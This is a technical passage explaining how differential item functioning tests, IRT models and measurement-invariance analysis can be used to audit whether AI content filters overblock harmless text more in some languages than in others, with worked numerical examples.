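ETS reports the result on a scale called MH D-DIF, which is 2.35 times the logarithm of the odds ratio. In the example, this is 2.35 × 0.70 = 1.65. A negative value on this scale means that a question is harder for the focal group, so the value for Arabic is −1.65 if we treat passing the filter as the correct answer. The classes depend only on the absolute value.

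Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, an introduction written for ETS, gives the rule for sorting questions into three classes:

| Class | Rule | Equivalent odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A, little or no DIF | not significantly different from 0, or below 1.0 in size | below 1.53, or not significant |
| B, small to moderate DIF | everything else | |
| C, the largest DIF | at least 1.5 in size, and significantly greater than 1.0 | at least 1.89, and significantly above 1.53 |

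The estimate in the example is large enough for class C, but class C also requires it to be significantly greater than 1.0. Its standard error on this scale is 0.35, so it is about 1.84 standard errors above 1.0. That is enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires 1.64, but not for a two-sided test, which requires 1.96. The filter is therefore in class C with a one-sided test and class B with a two-sided test.

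Zieky does not specify whether the test should be one-sided or two-sided. The usual version is one-sided, but Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, part of the manual for a program that analyses test data, describes a two-sided test. Another software guide, *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?*, requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 1.53. The example's lower end is 1.50, so under that rule it would be in class B. An auditor should choose a version before seeing the results.

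At ETS, the class determines how much scrutiny a question receives. Test developers choose class A questions where they can. They may use a class C question only if the test needs it and they judge that bias didn't cause the DIF, and a second reviewer must confirm that the question was necessary. If a question is found to be in class C after candidates have taken the exam, people who did not work on the test review it before ETS reports any scores.

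Class C is hard to reach. Zwick's 2012 review of ETS procedures found that the rule often detects little of the DIF that exists, even in large samples. This is partly because, if a question's true value is exactly 1.5, about half of all estimates will fall below 1.5, however many candidates take the exam.

The thresholds are also too lenient for many filters. An exam has dozens of questions, so one with slight DIF hardly changes anyone's score, but a filter's DIF can affect every message in a language. Suppose a filter blocks 10% of harmless English texts at some level of severity and has an odds ratio of 1.52 for Arabic. It then blocks about 14.5% of equally severe Arabic texts, which is about 45% more, yet its DIF still falls in class A.

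### The logistic regression model

In 1990 Swaminathan and Rogers introduced a DIF test based on logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For the filter, the model is:

logit P(block) = b0 + b1·severity + b2·language + b3·severity·language

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Language is 0 for English and 1 for Arabic. Here severity is −1 for mild, 0 for moderate and 1 for borderline texts. Each coefficient has its own meaning:

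- b0 sets the block rate for moderate English texts.
- b1 is the effect of one step in severity on English texts.
- b2 is the difference between Arabic and English at the moderate level. If b3 is zero, the difference is the same at every level, so b2 measures uniform DIF.
- b3 is the amount by which the difference changes with each step in severity. If it isn't zero, the DIF is non-uniform.

The value of b2 in the full model depends on how the auditor codes severity. If the auditor numbered the levels 1, 2 and 3 instead, b2 would describe the difference at level 0, where there are no texts. In this example, it would rise from 0.73 to 1.01 without any change in the data or the fitted curves.

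To test for DIF, the auditor fits three versions of the model, each with one more term than the last. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, a study for ETS, explains which comparisons test for which kind of DIF. The log-likelihood in the table measures how well a model fits the data, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Model | b1 | b2 | b3 | Log-likelihood | R² |
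|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 1.51 | | | −706.5 | 0.232 |
| Severity and language | 1.40 | 0.70 | | −695.2 | 0.249 |
| Full model | 1.49 | 0.73 | −0.14 | −695.0 | 0.249 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between two models' log-likelihoods. When one model has a single extra term, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Adding language raises the fit by 11.3, which gives a statistic of 22.6, strong evidence of uniform DIF. The coefficient b2 of 0.70 corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.01, almost the same as the Mantel–Haenszel result. Adding the interaction between severity and language gives a statistic of only 0.4, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. The odds ratio fell from 2.58 for mild texts to 1.91 for borderline ones, but only 25 mild texts were blocked in total, so chance easily explains the difference.

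Swaminathan and Rogers originally tested both kinds of DIF at once, by comparing the first model with the third. Paek simulated exams with 100 to 500 candidates per group and found that separate tests detected DIF somewhat more often than the joint test. The likelihood-ratio test also did slightly better than the Wald test, which Swaminathan and Rogers had used. Paek also explains that the two methods in this section tend to agree because one of the standard significance tests for b2, the score test, is nearly identical to the Mantel–Haenszel test if the model gives each severity level its own coefficient.

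### What logistic regression adds

Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*, point out that the Mantel–Haenszel test was not designed to detect non-uniform DIF. Filter B, from the earlier example, was stricter in Spanish with the mildest texts and more lenient with the most harmful ones. With 100 texts per level in each language, these differences cancel out and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1, so the test misses them. In the logistic model, however, b3 is about −0.55, more than four times its standard error.

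An auditor who prefers the Mantel–Haenszel test can add a second test for a trend in the odds ratios across levels. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, found in simulations that the two tests combined detected DIF well under various conditions, with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Logistic regression also makes it easier to match on several variables at once. To account for violent words as well as severity, the auditor adds one more term to the model. The Mantel–Haenszel test would need to split each severity level into texts with and without such words, which would raise the number of levels from three to six and leave fewer texts in each.

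Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, extends the model to ordered responses with more than two levels, such as questionnaire ratings. An auditor could use this version for a guard model with "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" labels, without first deciding which labels count as a block.

In exchange, the model with severity coded as a number assumes that each step in severity has the same effect on the log odds, which the Mantel–Haenszel test does not assume. This works well in the example, where the model with severity and language predicts English block rates of 2.5%, 9.4% and 29.7%, against actual rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. If the fit were poor, the auditor could give each severity level its own coefficient.

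Large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant, so an auditor also needs to measure how large the difference is. Zumbo's approach uses the change in R², which measures how much better the model predicts individual decisions once it includes language. Logistic regression has several versions of R². The table uses Nagelkerke's, which rises by 0.017 when language is added.

A widely used guideline treats any change in R² below 0.035 as negligible, but the ETS rule puts the same result in class B or C. The two classifications differ because R² depends on how common blocks are. The filter passes most texts in both languages, so knowing a text's language barely helps predict whether the filter will block it, even though the odds of a block are twice as high in Arabic. For overblocking, where block rates are usually low, a small change in R² should not reassure an auditor.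 The odds ratio and the standardised difference of 8.6 points describe the effect on users better.

### When severity ratings are wrong

As an earlier example showed, rating errors can make a fair filter seem biased if the languages differ in their mix of severity. To see how much of this false DIF remains in the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, suppose the filter is perfectly fair and blocks 2% of mild, 10% of moderate and 30% of borderline texts in both languages. The true mix of texts is the same as before. Raters now put one text in five at a neighbouring level, with errors at the moderate level split evenly between up and down. The expected results are:

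| Rated severity | English blocked | Arabic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 12 of 440 (2.7%) | 8.8 of 280 (3.1%) |
| Moderate | 40 of 440 (9.1%) | 51.2 of 440 (11.6%) |
| Borderline | 28 of 120 (23.3%) | 76 of 280 (27.1%) |

The filter seems stricter with Arabic at every level, and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 1.26. Without matching it would be 1.81, so matching on imperfect ratings removes most of the false difference. If the Arabic sample had been the milder one, the error would have gone in the other direction and could have hidden real DIF.

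Collecting more texts does not help. A ratio of 1.26 would usually not be statistically significant with 1,000 texts per language, but it usually would be with 5,000, and the auditor would then have convincing evidence of a bias that doesn't exist. Errors of this size could explain part of the original result of 2.02, but not all of it. An auditor can estimate the error rate by having a second group rate some of the texts, and then repeat this calculation for a fair filter to see how much false DIF to expect.

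Broad levels have the same effect as mistaken ratings. With only three levels, most Arabic texts in the borderline group could be close to violating the policy while most English ones are not. A fair filter would then block more of the Arabic texts, even if every text was rated correctly.

In exams and in the many-filter design, the matching variable is usually a total score, which has its own problems. Holland and Thayer showed that a fair question passes the Mantel–Haenszel test under the Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty. This result doesn't hold for questions in general, an issue Zwick (1989) examined in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*.

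The harm may be small when a test is long. *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* found that matching on observed scores and matching on true ability gave similar odds ratios, even when the groups differed considerably in ability. Paek likewise expected little trouble with a 41-question test. This gives limited reassurance about the single-filter design, where one rating on a three-level scale replaces a score from 40 questions.

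A total score may also include biased questions. ETS therefore runs a preliminary analysis, removes questions with high DIF from the matching score, and repeats the analysis. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction but can weaken it when the DIF is balanced. She recommends the procedure when the pattern is unknown.

### When there is too little data at each level

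Finer severity levels would make the matching more exact but leave less data at each level. A level adds nothing to either Mantel–Haenszel sum if its texts are all in one language, or if the filter blocks all of them or none of them. If this happens at every level, the odds ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If only the second sum is zero, the ratio is infinite.

The example has enough data for three levels, but not for many more. The filter blocked only ten mild English texts. If the auditor split the mild group into ten finer levels, each would contain one of these blocks on average, and some would probably have none.

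The problem is much worse in a many-filter design, because even such a design has few filters. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the Mantel–Haenszel test gave no result for about 32% of the prompt-language combinations. The share was 37% among the anchor items.

The A, B and C classes were no more useful, because nearly all prompts ended up in class C when Zhang and colleagues classified them by their worst result. They attribute this to large differences between whole languages in their data, since ETS had calibrated its thresholds for small differences. Taking the worst of nine results per prompt also makes an extreme class more likely. Even the anchor items, which were chosen for their stability, had a median of 3.94 on the ETS scale (an odds ratio of more than 5), while the other prompts had a median of 2.94. The anchors thus seemed to have more DIF than the rest, which the researchers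 attribute to the test's instability.

They relied mainly on logistic regression instead. It uses all the scores to fit one curve per language, so it doesn't need several configurations at each score. On this test the anchor items did show less DIF, with a median chi-square statistic of 20.0 against 51.8 for the other prompts. The changes in R² were much closer, at 0.056 and 0.063. The anchor items also showed non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine languages, so they were only relatively stable.

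Logistic regression can also fail when a filter blocks no texts in one language. The best-fitting value of b2 is then minus infinity, and ordinary software will report a meaningless number or an error. Special versions of the method keep the estimate finite, but they do not add the information missing from the data.

With enough data, the Mantel–Haenszel test generally works as intended. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* found no more false alarms than expected in simulated exams. But at the 5% level, even a sound test will flag about one in twenty fair prompts. A study the size of Zhang and colleagues', with 315 prompts and nine languages besides English, would produce about 140 false alarms unless the auditor corrects for the number of tests.

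## Can the method detect a filter that is stricter across a whole language?

The method can detect such a filter only with information from outside the filter's own decisions. If a filter is stricter by the same amount on every Arabic prompt, no single prompt stands out, and a DIF test that matches on the total number of blocks finds nothing. Item response theory (IRT) makes the problem easier to see because it has separate terms for the strictness of a filter and the properties of a prompt. An auditor cannot divide a language-wide shift between these terms using the responses alone, and so has to add an assumption.

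### Strictness and difficulty on one scale

The simplest IRT model is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model:

P(block) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ is the filter's strictness, and β is the prompt's difficulty, meaning the strictness at which a filter has a 50% chance of blocking the prompt. Only strict filters are therefore likely to block a prompt with a high difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A filter with strictness 0 blocks prompts of difficulty 0, 1 and 2 about 50%, 27% and 12% of the time, respectively.

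The equation looks like logistic regression, but the auditor does not have to supply a matching variable. Software estimates every filter's strictness and every prompt's difficulty together, from the record of which filters blocked which prompts.

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination parameter, α, for each prompt:

P(block) = σ(α(θ − β))

A prompt's discrimination is how sharply it separates strict filters from lenient ones. For a prompt with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 0.5, increasing a filter's strictness from 0 to 2 raises the block rate from 38% to 62%. With a discrimination of 2, the same increase raises the block rate from 12% to 88%.

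Zhang and colleagues chose the two-parameter model for their study of mostly harmful prompts because it fitted the data better. The simpler model assumes that all prompts have equal discrimination, but theirs ranged from 0.27 to 8.11. The choice hardly affected the estimates of how safe each tested model was, which correlated at 0.98 between the two versions.

### Adding languages to the model

To compare languages, Zhang and colleagues extended the two-parameter model:

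P(refuse) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

They used it to predict safe refusals. To study overblocking, an auditor could fit the same equation to harmless prompts, where a refusal is a false positive. The symbols would then have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning for harmless prompts |
|---|---|
| θ_j | strictness of filter j in English |
| δ_jL | how much stricter filter j is in language L than in English |
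| β_i | difficulty of prompt i in English |
| γ_L | change in difficulty that all prompts share in language L |
| τ_iL | further change in difficulty for prompt i in language L, which is its DIF |
| α_i | discrimination of prompt i |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English.

A positive τ is worrying for harmful prompts, because it means that the prompt is unusually hard for models to refuse in that language. For harmless prompts, the worrying sign is negative, which means that filters block the prompt too easily in that language compared with the other prompts.

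Suppose a filter has a strictness of 0 in English, and a harmless prompt has a difficulty and discrimination of 1. The filter blocks the English version 27% of the time. For Arabic, suppose δ is 0.3, γ is −0.5 and τ is −0.4. The term in square brackets is then 0.3 − (1 − 0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2, and the block rate is 55%. Without the prompt's own DIF (τ), it would be 45%.

The model assumes that each prompt has the same discrimination in every language, so τ can represent only uniform DIF. This assumption is probably too simple. Even the anchor items that Zhang and colleagues chose for their stability showed some non-uniform DIF, and Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination was much less consistent across languages than difficulty was, at least for maths and general knowledge questions.

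### A shift that no prompt reveals

The invented example below has four harmless prompts, each with a discrimination of 1. The block rates are for a filter with a strictness of 0.

| Prompt | Difficulty, English | Difficulty, Arabic | Blocked, English | Blocked, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 8% | 50% |

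The filter blocks each of the first three prompts more often in Arabic than in English, and a user would certainly notice. But a test that uses only these prompts and matches on total blocks compares the filter's Arabic results with the English results of a filter that has the same total. That filter has a strictness of 1 and blocks the three English prompts 73%, 50% and 27% of the time. The Arabic rates are the same, so the test finds no DIF in any prompt.

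The Mantel–Haenszel test has this limitation when it matches on total score. *Item Response Theory* (2021), an overview of these models, notes that the test implicitly assumes every item except the one under study is free of DIF. In the example, each prompt looks normal because the other two have shifted just as much.

The fourth prompt does stand out, because its difficulty falls by 2.5 while that of the others falls by 1. If the auditor matches on the first three prompts, the comparison is again with an English filter of strictness 1, which blocks the fourth prompt 18% of the time. The Arabic rate is 50%, a gap of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. The test therefore detects only the part of the shift that the other prompts do not share.

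### Why only relative DIF can be identified

More data would not solve this problem. The auditor can describe the same block rates in several ways, depending on how much of the change belongs to the language as a whole:

| Assumption | Language-wide change | τ of prompts 1–3 | τ of prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1–3 have no DIF | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Prompt 4 has no DIF | −2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| DIF averages zero over all four | −1.375 | +0.375 | −1.125 |
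| There is no language-wide change | 0 | −1 | −2.5 |

All four descriptions predict exactly the same block rates, so we cannot choose between them by how well they fit the data. In the first, filters block the fourth prompt too easily in Arabic. In the second, they treat the fourth prompt normally and block the other three too rarely.

Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, argue that the method is fundamentally unable to detect a uniform shift in difficulty across items. Under the Rasch model, responses show only how difficult items are relative to one another within each group, so such a shift looks the same as a difference in average ability. The paper quotes a 1981 statement by Scheuneman, who had supplied the standard definition of an unbiased question, that the average bias across items becomes part of the apparent difference between groups.

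Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that researchers should define DIF for pairs of items. In the example, the first and fourth prompts are 2.5 apart in English and 1 apart in Arabic. That change of 1.5 is the same in every row of the table. The data show that the two prompts have moved relative to each other, but not which one moved.

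The choice of anchors can greatly change how many people pass a test. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen describe an invented test of three sums for primary and secondary pupils. The second and third sums keep their relative difficulty in both groups, but the first changes position relative to them. An analyst could use the second and third as anchors because they form the larger stable set, or use the first because curriculum experts expect both groups to find it easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but at the same pass mark, half of one group passes in the first analysis and about 10% in the second.

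Many methods resolve this by assuming that most items have no DIF. Bechger and Maris call this an opinion that evidence cannot prove or refute. The assumption also makes whether an item is flagged depend on the other items in the test. If an auditor added ten prompts that behaved like the fourth one, those eleven would be the majority, and the other three would appear to have DIF.

Sometimes there may be no majority. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen analysed a 15-item section of an intelligence test that one sample of 12-year-olds took on a computer and another took on paper. The items looked the same in both versions, but they appeared to fall into three clusters, of seven, five and three items, whose difficulties had shifted relative to one another.

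### What outside information can add

An anchor item is a prompt known to be equally difficult in both languages, so the auditor can use it to compare the filter's strictness. If the first prompt in the example is an anchor, its higher block rate in Arabic cannot come from the prompt, so the filter must be stricter in Arabic by 1. The auditor needs evidence other than the block rates that the prompt is equally difficult in both languages. A request to explain the Unix command "kill -9" might be a suitable anchor because it leaves a translator little to change, though native speakers would still have to check it.

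If software picks an anchor prompt for its statistical stability, we can conclude only that the prompt changed about as much as most others did. In their 2026 review, *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang stress that an item can serve as an anchor without being free of DIF. Dhar and colleagues, for instance, used as anchors the quarter of their questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. This is a sensible way to find questions with unusual changes, but it can't detect a shift that affects every question equally, because such a shift doesn't change the ranking.

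Severity ratings do not depend on the filter, so when they serve as the reference in a single-filter design, extra strictness throughout Arabic appears as uniform DIF, provided that a rating means the same thing in both languages. Filter A reached each block rate one severity level earlier in Spanish than in English. If the Spanish raters placed every text one level too high, a Spanish text rated 2 would really belong at level 1, where the filter blocks 25% of Spanish texts. It also blocks 25% of English texts rated 2, so the rating error would hide the filter's extra strictness at almost every level, and the filter would seem fair. If the Spanish raters were too lenient instead, a fair filter would seem too strict throughout Spanish.

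Paired testing, which runs both versions of each prompt through one filter, measures how much more often the filter blocks the Arabic versions, but it does not explain the difference. The filter may be stricter in Arabic, or the translations may be more severe. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 61 configurations in all ten languages, but their equation also lets each configuration's strictness vary by language, through δ. To attribute the whole difference to the filter, the auditor must assume that the translations are as severe as the originals on average. Occasional mistranslations in both directions would roughly cancel out, but a translator who consistently softened the wording would hide some of the filter's extra strictness.

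Testing several filters on the same pairs helps to detect whether one becomes stricter than another across a whole language. Suppose the log odds of a block rise by 1 from English to Arabic for one filter, and by 0.2 for another. The translations contributed equally to both changes, so the first filter became stricter by 0.8 relative to the second. This is the difference between the two filters' values of δ in the equation, and the auditor can estimate it without any anchors.

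By the same reasoning, severe Dutch prompts are an unlikely explanation for Llama 3.3's high refusal rate in Dutch, because no other model in that test had one. Comparing filters this way assumes that the translations affect them all similarly, and it cannot detect a bias they all share. If every developer's training data presented ordinary Arabic words mainly in violent contexts, every filter could be too strict in Arabic and none would differ noticeably from the others.

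### How Zhang and colleagues chose their anchors

Zhang and colleagues used the responses to look for anchors. They first removed prompts that drew a safe response less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, since such prompts are of little use for telling models apart. For each remaining prompt, they calculated Lord's chi-square, which compares an item's estimated parameters in two groups.

*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a new physics test, describes the steps. The analyst estimates the item parameters separately for each group, links the two sets to a common scale, and tests whether the linked parameters are equal. In the one-parameter version, the test statistic is the squared difference between the two difficulty estimates divided by the sum of their squared standard errors.

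The result depends heavily on the link. Suppose every difficulty in the four-prompt example has a standard error of 0.3. If the auditor compares the English and Arabic difficulties directly, the first three prompts each have a chi-square of 1² ÷ 0.18 = 5.6, and the fourth has 34.7. All four exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. If the auditor first adds 1 to every Arabic difficulty, the first three chi-squares drop to zero and the fourth drops to 12.5.

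Zhang and colleagues calculated the statistic between English and each of the nine other languages, averaged the nine values for each prompt, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. They had to do this before fixing a common scale, and they acknowledge the risk of circularity. As a check, they compared the resulting ranking of prompts with the rankings from logistic regression and the Mantel–Haenszel test, and found modest rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.24, respectively. Both tests match on total scores, so they could not have revealed a shift common to all prompts either.

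The more traditional procedure, iterative purification, did not work. It resembles the way ETS cleans its matching scores, but continues until the set of anchors stops changing. It removed every prompt, because a prompt that was stable in one language was often unstable in another. When the researchers left out the initial 5%–95% filter, the procedure did find anchors, but their difficulties were too similar to fix the scale. The estimates of γ and τ then correlated at 0.94, so the model could hardly separate a language-wide change from changes in individual prompts.

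Simulations in *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* provide some independent support for choosing a small set by rank. The 20% of items with the least evidence of DIF formed the least contaminated set in most conditions. On average, only 0.68% of the items in this set had DIF. An iterative procedure usually produced the most contaminated set.

Zhang and colleagues gave the anchors' τ values a narrow prior distribution rather than fixing them at exactly zero. This starting assumption keeps the values very close to zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise. The other prompts had a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few remain large. In the four-prompt example, a horseshoe prior would favour the first description in the table, with a language-wide change of −1 and one unusual prompt.

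The researchers report that the horseshoe prior separated the two kinds of change better than a normal prior. The correlation between γ and the average τ was 0.08 with the horseshoe prior and −0.19 with the normal prior. Each correlation is based on only nine languages, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A low correlation also would not prove that the model had separated the two kinds of change correctly.

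The choice of reference language also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference and compared the lists of the 100 prompt-language pairs with the highest τ. Two lists shared about 55 pairs on average. Chance would produce only three or four, so the method finds something real, but nearly half of the most extreme cases depended on the reference.

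### What happens when all the DIF runs one way

To test their method, Zhang and colleagues simulated data of the same size as the real data, in which they knew which prompts had DIF. Typical DIF was 0.46, enough to raise a block rate from 27% to 37%. They varied the share of prompts with DIF and the direction of the DIF, and ran each combination 300 times. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that actually had DIF.

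| Prompts with DIF | Half in each direction | 59% one way, 41% the other | All one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

When DIF was balanced, only about 4% of the anchors were contaminated, even with DIF in half of the prompts. When all the DIF ran in one direction, 60% were contaminated, which is worse than picking 40 prompts at random. In that condition, half of the prompts shifted together and the other half did not shift, so the responses contain little information about which half is normal.

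The middle column is meant to be realistic. It reproduces the split that Zhang and colleagues found in their estimated τ values, 59% positive and 41% negative. But those estimates come from a model that had already used anchors to set the zero point. If most prompts in a language had shifted in the same direction, the model could have absorbed the common part of the shift into γ or δ, leaving τ values that split fairly evenly. The researchers regard this condition as a consistency check, not as independent validation.

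Overblocking may well shift most affected items in the same direction. A filter that treats an ordinary Arabic word as a sign of violence will block more harmless prompts that contain it, but there is no obvious reason it would block fewer of the others. Contrast items make a one-sided pattern more likely, because auditors choose them for their resemblance to harmful prompts.

Suppose 60 of 100 harmless prompts contain words that make filters more likely to block them in Arabic, which lowers their difficulty by 1. The other 40 are equally difficult in both languages. A method that takes its anchors from the largest stable group will use some of the 60 and estimate a language-wide change of −1. The 60 prompts then have a τ of 0, and the other 40 have a τ of +1, as if filters blocked them too rarely in Arabic. An auditor searching for negative values of τ would find none, even though filters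 overblock most of the test set in Arabic.

The extra blocking still shows up in γ and δ, so an auditor should report the language-wide difference together with the results for individual prompts. The size of that difference is uncertain because it depends on which prompts are used as anchors. An auditor who had chosen anchors from the other 40 prompts would have found no language-wide difference and 60 overblocked prompts.

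Statisticians have no general solution to this problem. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, note that common ways of choosing anchors assume either that DIF is balanced or that most items have none. They add that nobody can check with real data whether the choice was right. Wallin and Huang list widespread or one-sided DIF as an unresolved problem for methods that do not start from known anchors. If plausible assumptions lead to different conclusions, they recommend reporting the disagreement instead of choosing the best-fitting model.

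## When do a filter's scores mean the same thing in two languages?

A filter's scores mean the same thing in two languages if equally severe texts get the same scores in both, apart from random errors of the same typical size. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. Without it, the same threshold can be stricter in one language than in the other. An auditor usually needs several scores per text to test for it. As with DIF methods, a shift that affects most of the scores can look like a real difference in severity.

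The methods covered so far use only a filter's decisions. A classifier's score holds more information, since texts that score 0.02 and 0.49 both pass a threshold of 0.5.

### One threshold, two policies

Researchers usually describe such scores with a factor model:

x = ν + λη + ε

Here x is the score and η is the text's severity, which nobody observes directly. The intercept ν is the expected score of a text with zero severity. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of severity, and ε is random error. Each language can have its own intercept, loading and error variance.

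Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, the slope is 0.6 in both English and Spanish, and the filter blocks texts that score at least 0.5. Without random error, the filter blocks a text if its severity is at least (0.5 − ν) ÷ 0.6, where ν is the intercept.

| | Intercept | Expected score at severity 0.5 | Severity at which blocking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

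If the policy allows everything below a severity of 0.67, the shared threshold is right for English but wrongly blocks every Spanish text with a severity between 0.33 and 0.67. A separate threshold of 0.70 for Spanish would make the filter enforce the same policy in both languages.

Random error makes the boundary less sharp. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter blocks 16% of English texts with a severity of 0.5 and 84% of equally severe Spanish ones.

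Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*, give the formal definition of measurement invariance. With L for language, it is:

P(x | η, L) = P(x | η)

This has the same form as Scheuneman's definition of an unbiased exam question, but it covers the whole distribution of scores, not just the chance of a correct answer.

An auditor with only one score per text and no severity ratings cannot check whether scores mean the same thing in both languages. If the average score is 0.35 in English and 0.55 in Spanish, the Spanish intercept may be 0.20 higher, or the Spanish texts may be 0.33 more severe. The factor model therefore needs several measurements of each text, called indicators, such as the scores of four classifiers.

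### The four levels of invariance

Researchers test for invariance in steps, each holding more of the model equal. The first three columns below apply these steps to a filter. The last column follows the review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023).

| Level | What is equal | Example of a failure | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | which indicators reflect which trait | all four scores follow severity in English, but two of them mostly follow profanity in Thai | none |
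| Metric | also the loadings | a score rises by 0.6 per unit of severity in English and 0.4 in Thai | how strongly severity goes with something else, such as the number of user reports |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | equally severe texts score 0.20 higher in Spanish | the average severity of texts in each language |
| Strict | also the error variances | scores vary more in Arabic among equally severe texts | the same as scalar |

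When metric invariance fails, the direction of the bias can depend on the blocking threshold. Suppose the expected score at severity η is 0.10 + 0.6η in English and 0.20 + 0.4η in Thai. At a threshold of 0.3, blocking starts at a severity of 0.33 in English and 0.25 in Thai, so the filter is stricter in Thai. At a threshold of 0.5, blocking starts at 0.67 in English and 0.75 in Thai, so the filter is stricter in English.

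Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip the strict level because it makes no difference to comparisons of averages, but it matters a great deal for a filter. Suppose English and Arabic texts of severity η get the same average score, 0.10 + 0.6η, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 in English and 0.15 in Arabic. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks 2% of harmless English texts with a severity of 0.5 and 25% of equally severe Arabic ones. It also lets through about 5% of harmful English texts with a severity of 0.8 and 30% of equally severe Arabic ones.

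Even strict invariance does not guarantee equal false positive rates. In an invented example by Lai and colleagues, a test works identically for two groups, but one group averages half a standard deviation higher on the trait. When the test is used to select the top quarter of everyone, it wrongly selects 13.2% of the unqualified people in the higher group and 9.6% in the lower one. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that this conflict between invariance and equal error rates is general, and Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, correct and extend their results. If a filter's false positive rates differ between languages for this reason, the difference is impact rather than DIF.

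### How the levels correspond to DIF

A threshold turns the factor model into an IRT model. If the errors follow a logistic distribution with spread s, and c is the threshold, then:

P(block) = σ((λ/s)(η − (c − ν)/λ))

This is the two-parameter model with the text's severity in place of the filter's strictness. The difficulty is (c − ν)/λ, which is 0.67 for English and 0.33 for Spanish in the first example. The discrimination is λ/s.

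If scalar invariance fails but loadings and errors are equal across the two languages, only an item's difficulty differs, which produces uniform DIF. If metric invariance fails, the item's discrimination differs, which produces non-uniform DIF.

When strict invariance fails, the discrimination also changes, because noisier scores flatten the block curve just as a smaller loading does. An auditor can tell these two problems apart with the scores, but not with only the decisions at one threshold.

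### Testing the levels

The standard method is multi-group factor analysis, which fits the factor model to all languages at once. The auditor first fits the configural model, then requires loadings to be equal across languages, then intercepts, and finally error variances. The models are nested, since each adds a restriction to the one before. If a restriction makes the fit much worse, that level of invariance fails.

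A chi-square test can compare the models, but in large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences, so researchers also look at changes in fit indices. The most common is the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which the indicators are unrelated, with 1 as the best value. Two others, RMSEA and SRMR, measure misfit, so lower values are better.

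The usual rule is that invariance holds if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. Leitgöb and colleagues cite several sources for this rule, including Chen's *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007). Chen's simulations found the CFI and RMSEA about equally sensitive to unequal loadings, intercepts and error variances, while the SRMR reacted more to loadings. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, also limits the change in RMSEA to 0.015 and the change in SRMR to 0.030 for loadings and 0.010 for intercepts. It notes, however, that there is no consensus on these values.

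The choice of cut-off can decide the result. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a much stricter limit of 0.002 on the drop in CFI worked well in simulations. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compares English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic a technology seems. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.003, which is within the usual limit but over the stricter one.

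A change in CFI does not measure how many texts cross a filter's threshold either, so an auditor should also report the severity at which blocking starts in each language, as in the first example.

### When only some indicators are invariant

Full invariance is rare in survey data, so many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which only some indicators have equal parameters. Two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare averages, a suggestion that Leitgöb and colleagues trace to 1989. Some later studies found that two were not enough, but simulations from 2019 supported the suggestion under various conditions. The two indicators act as anchors, so the auditor still needs a reason to believe they behave alike in both languages.

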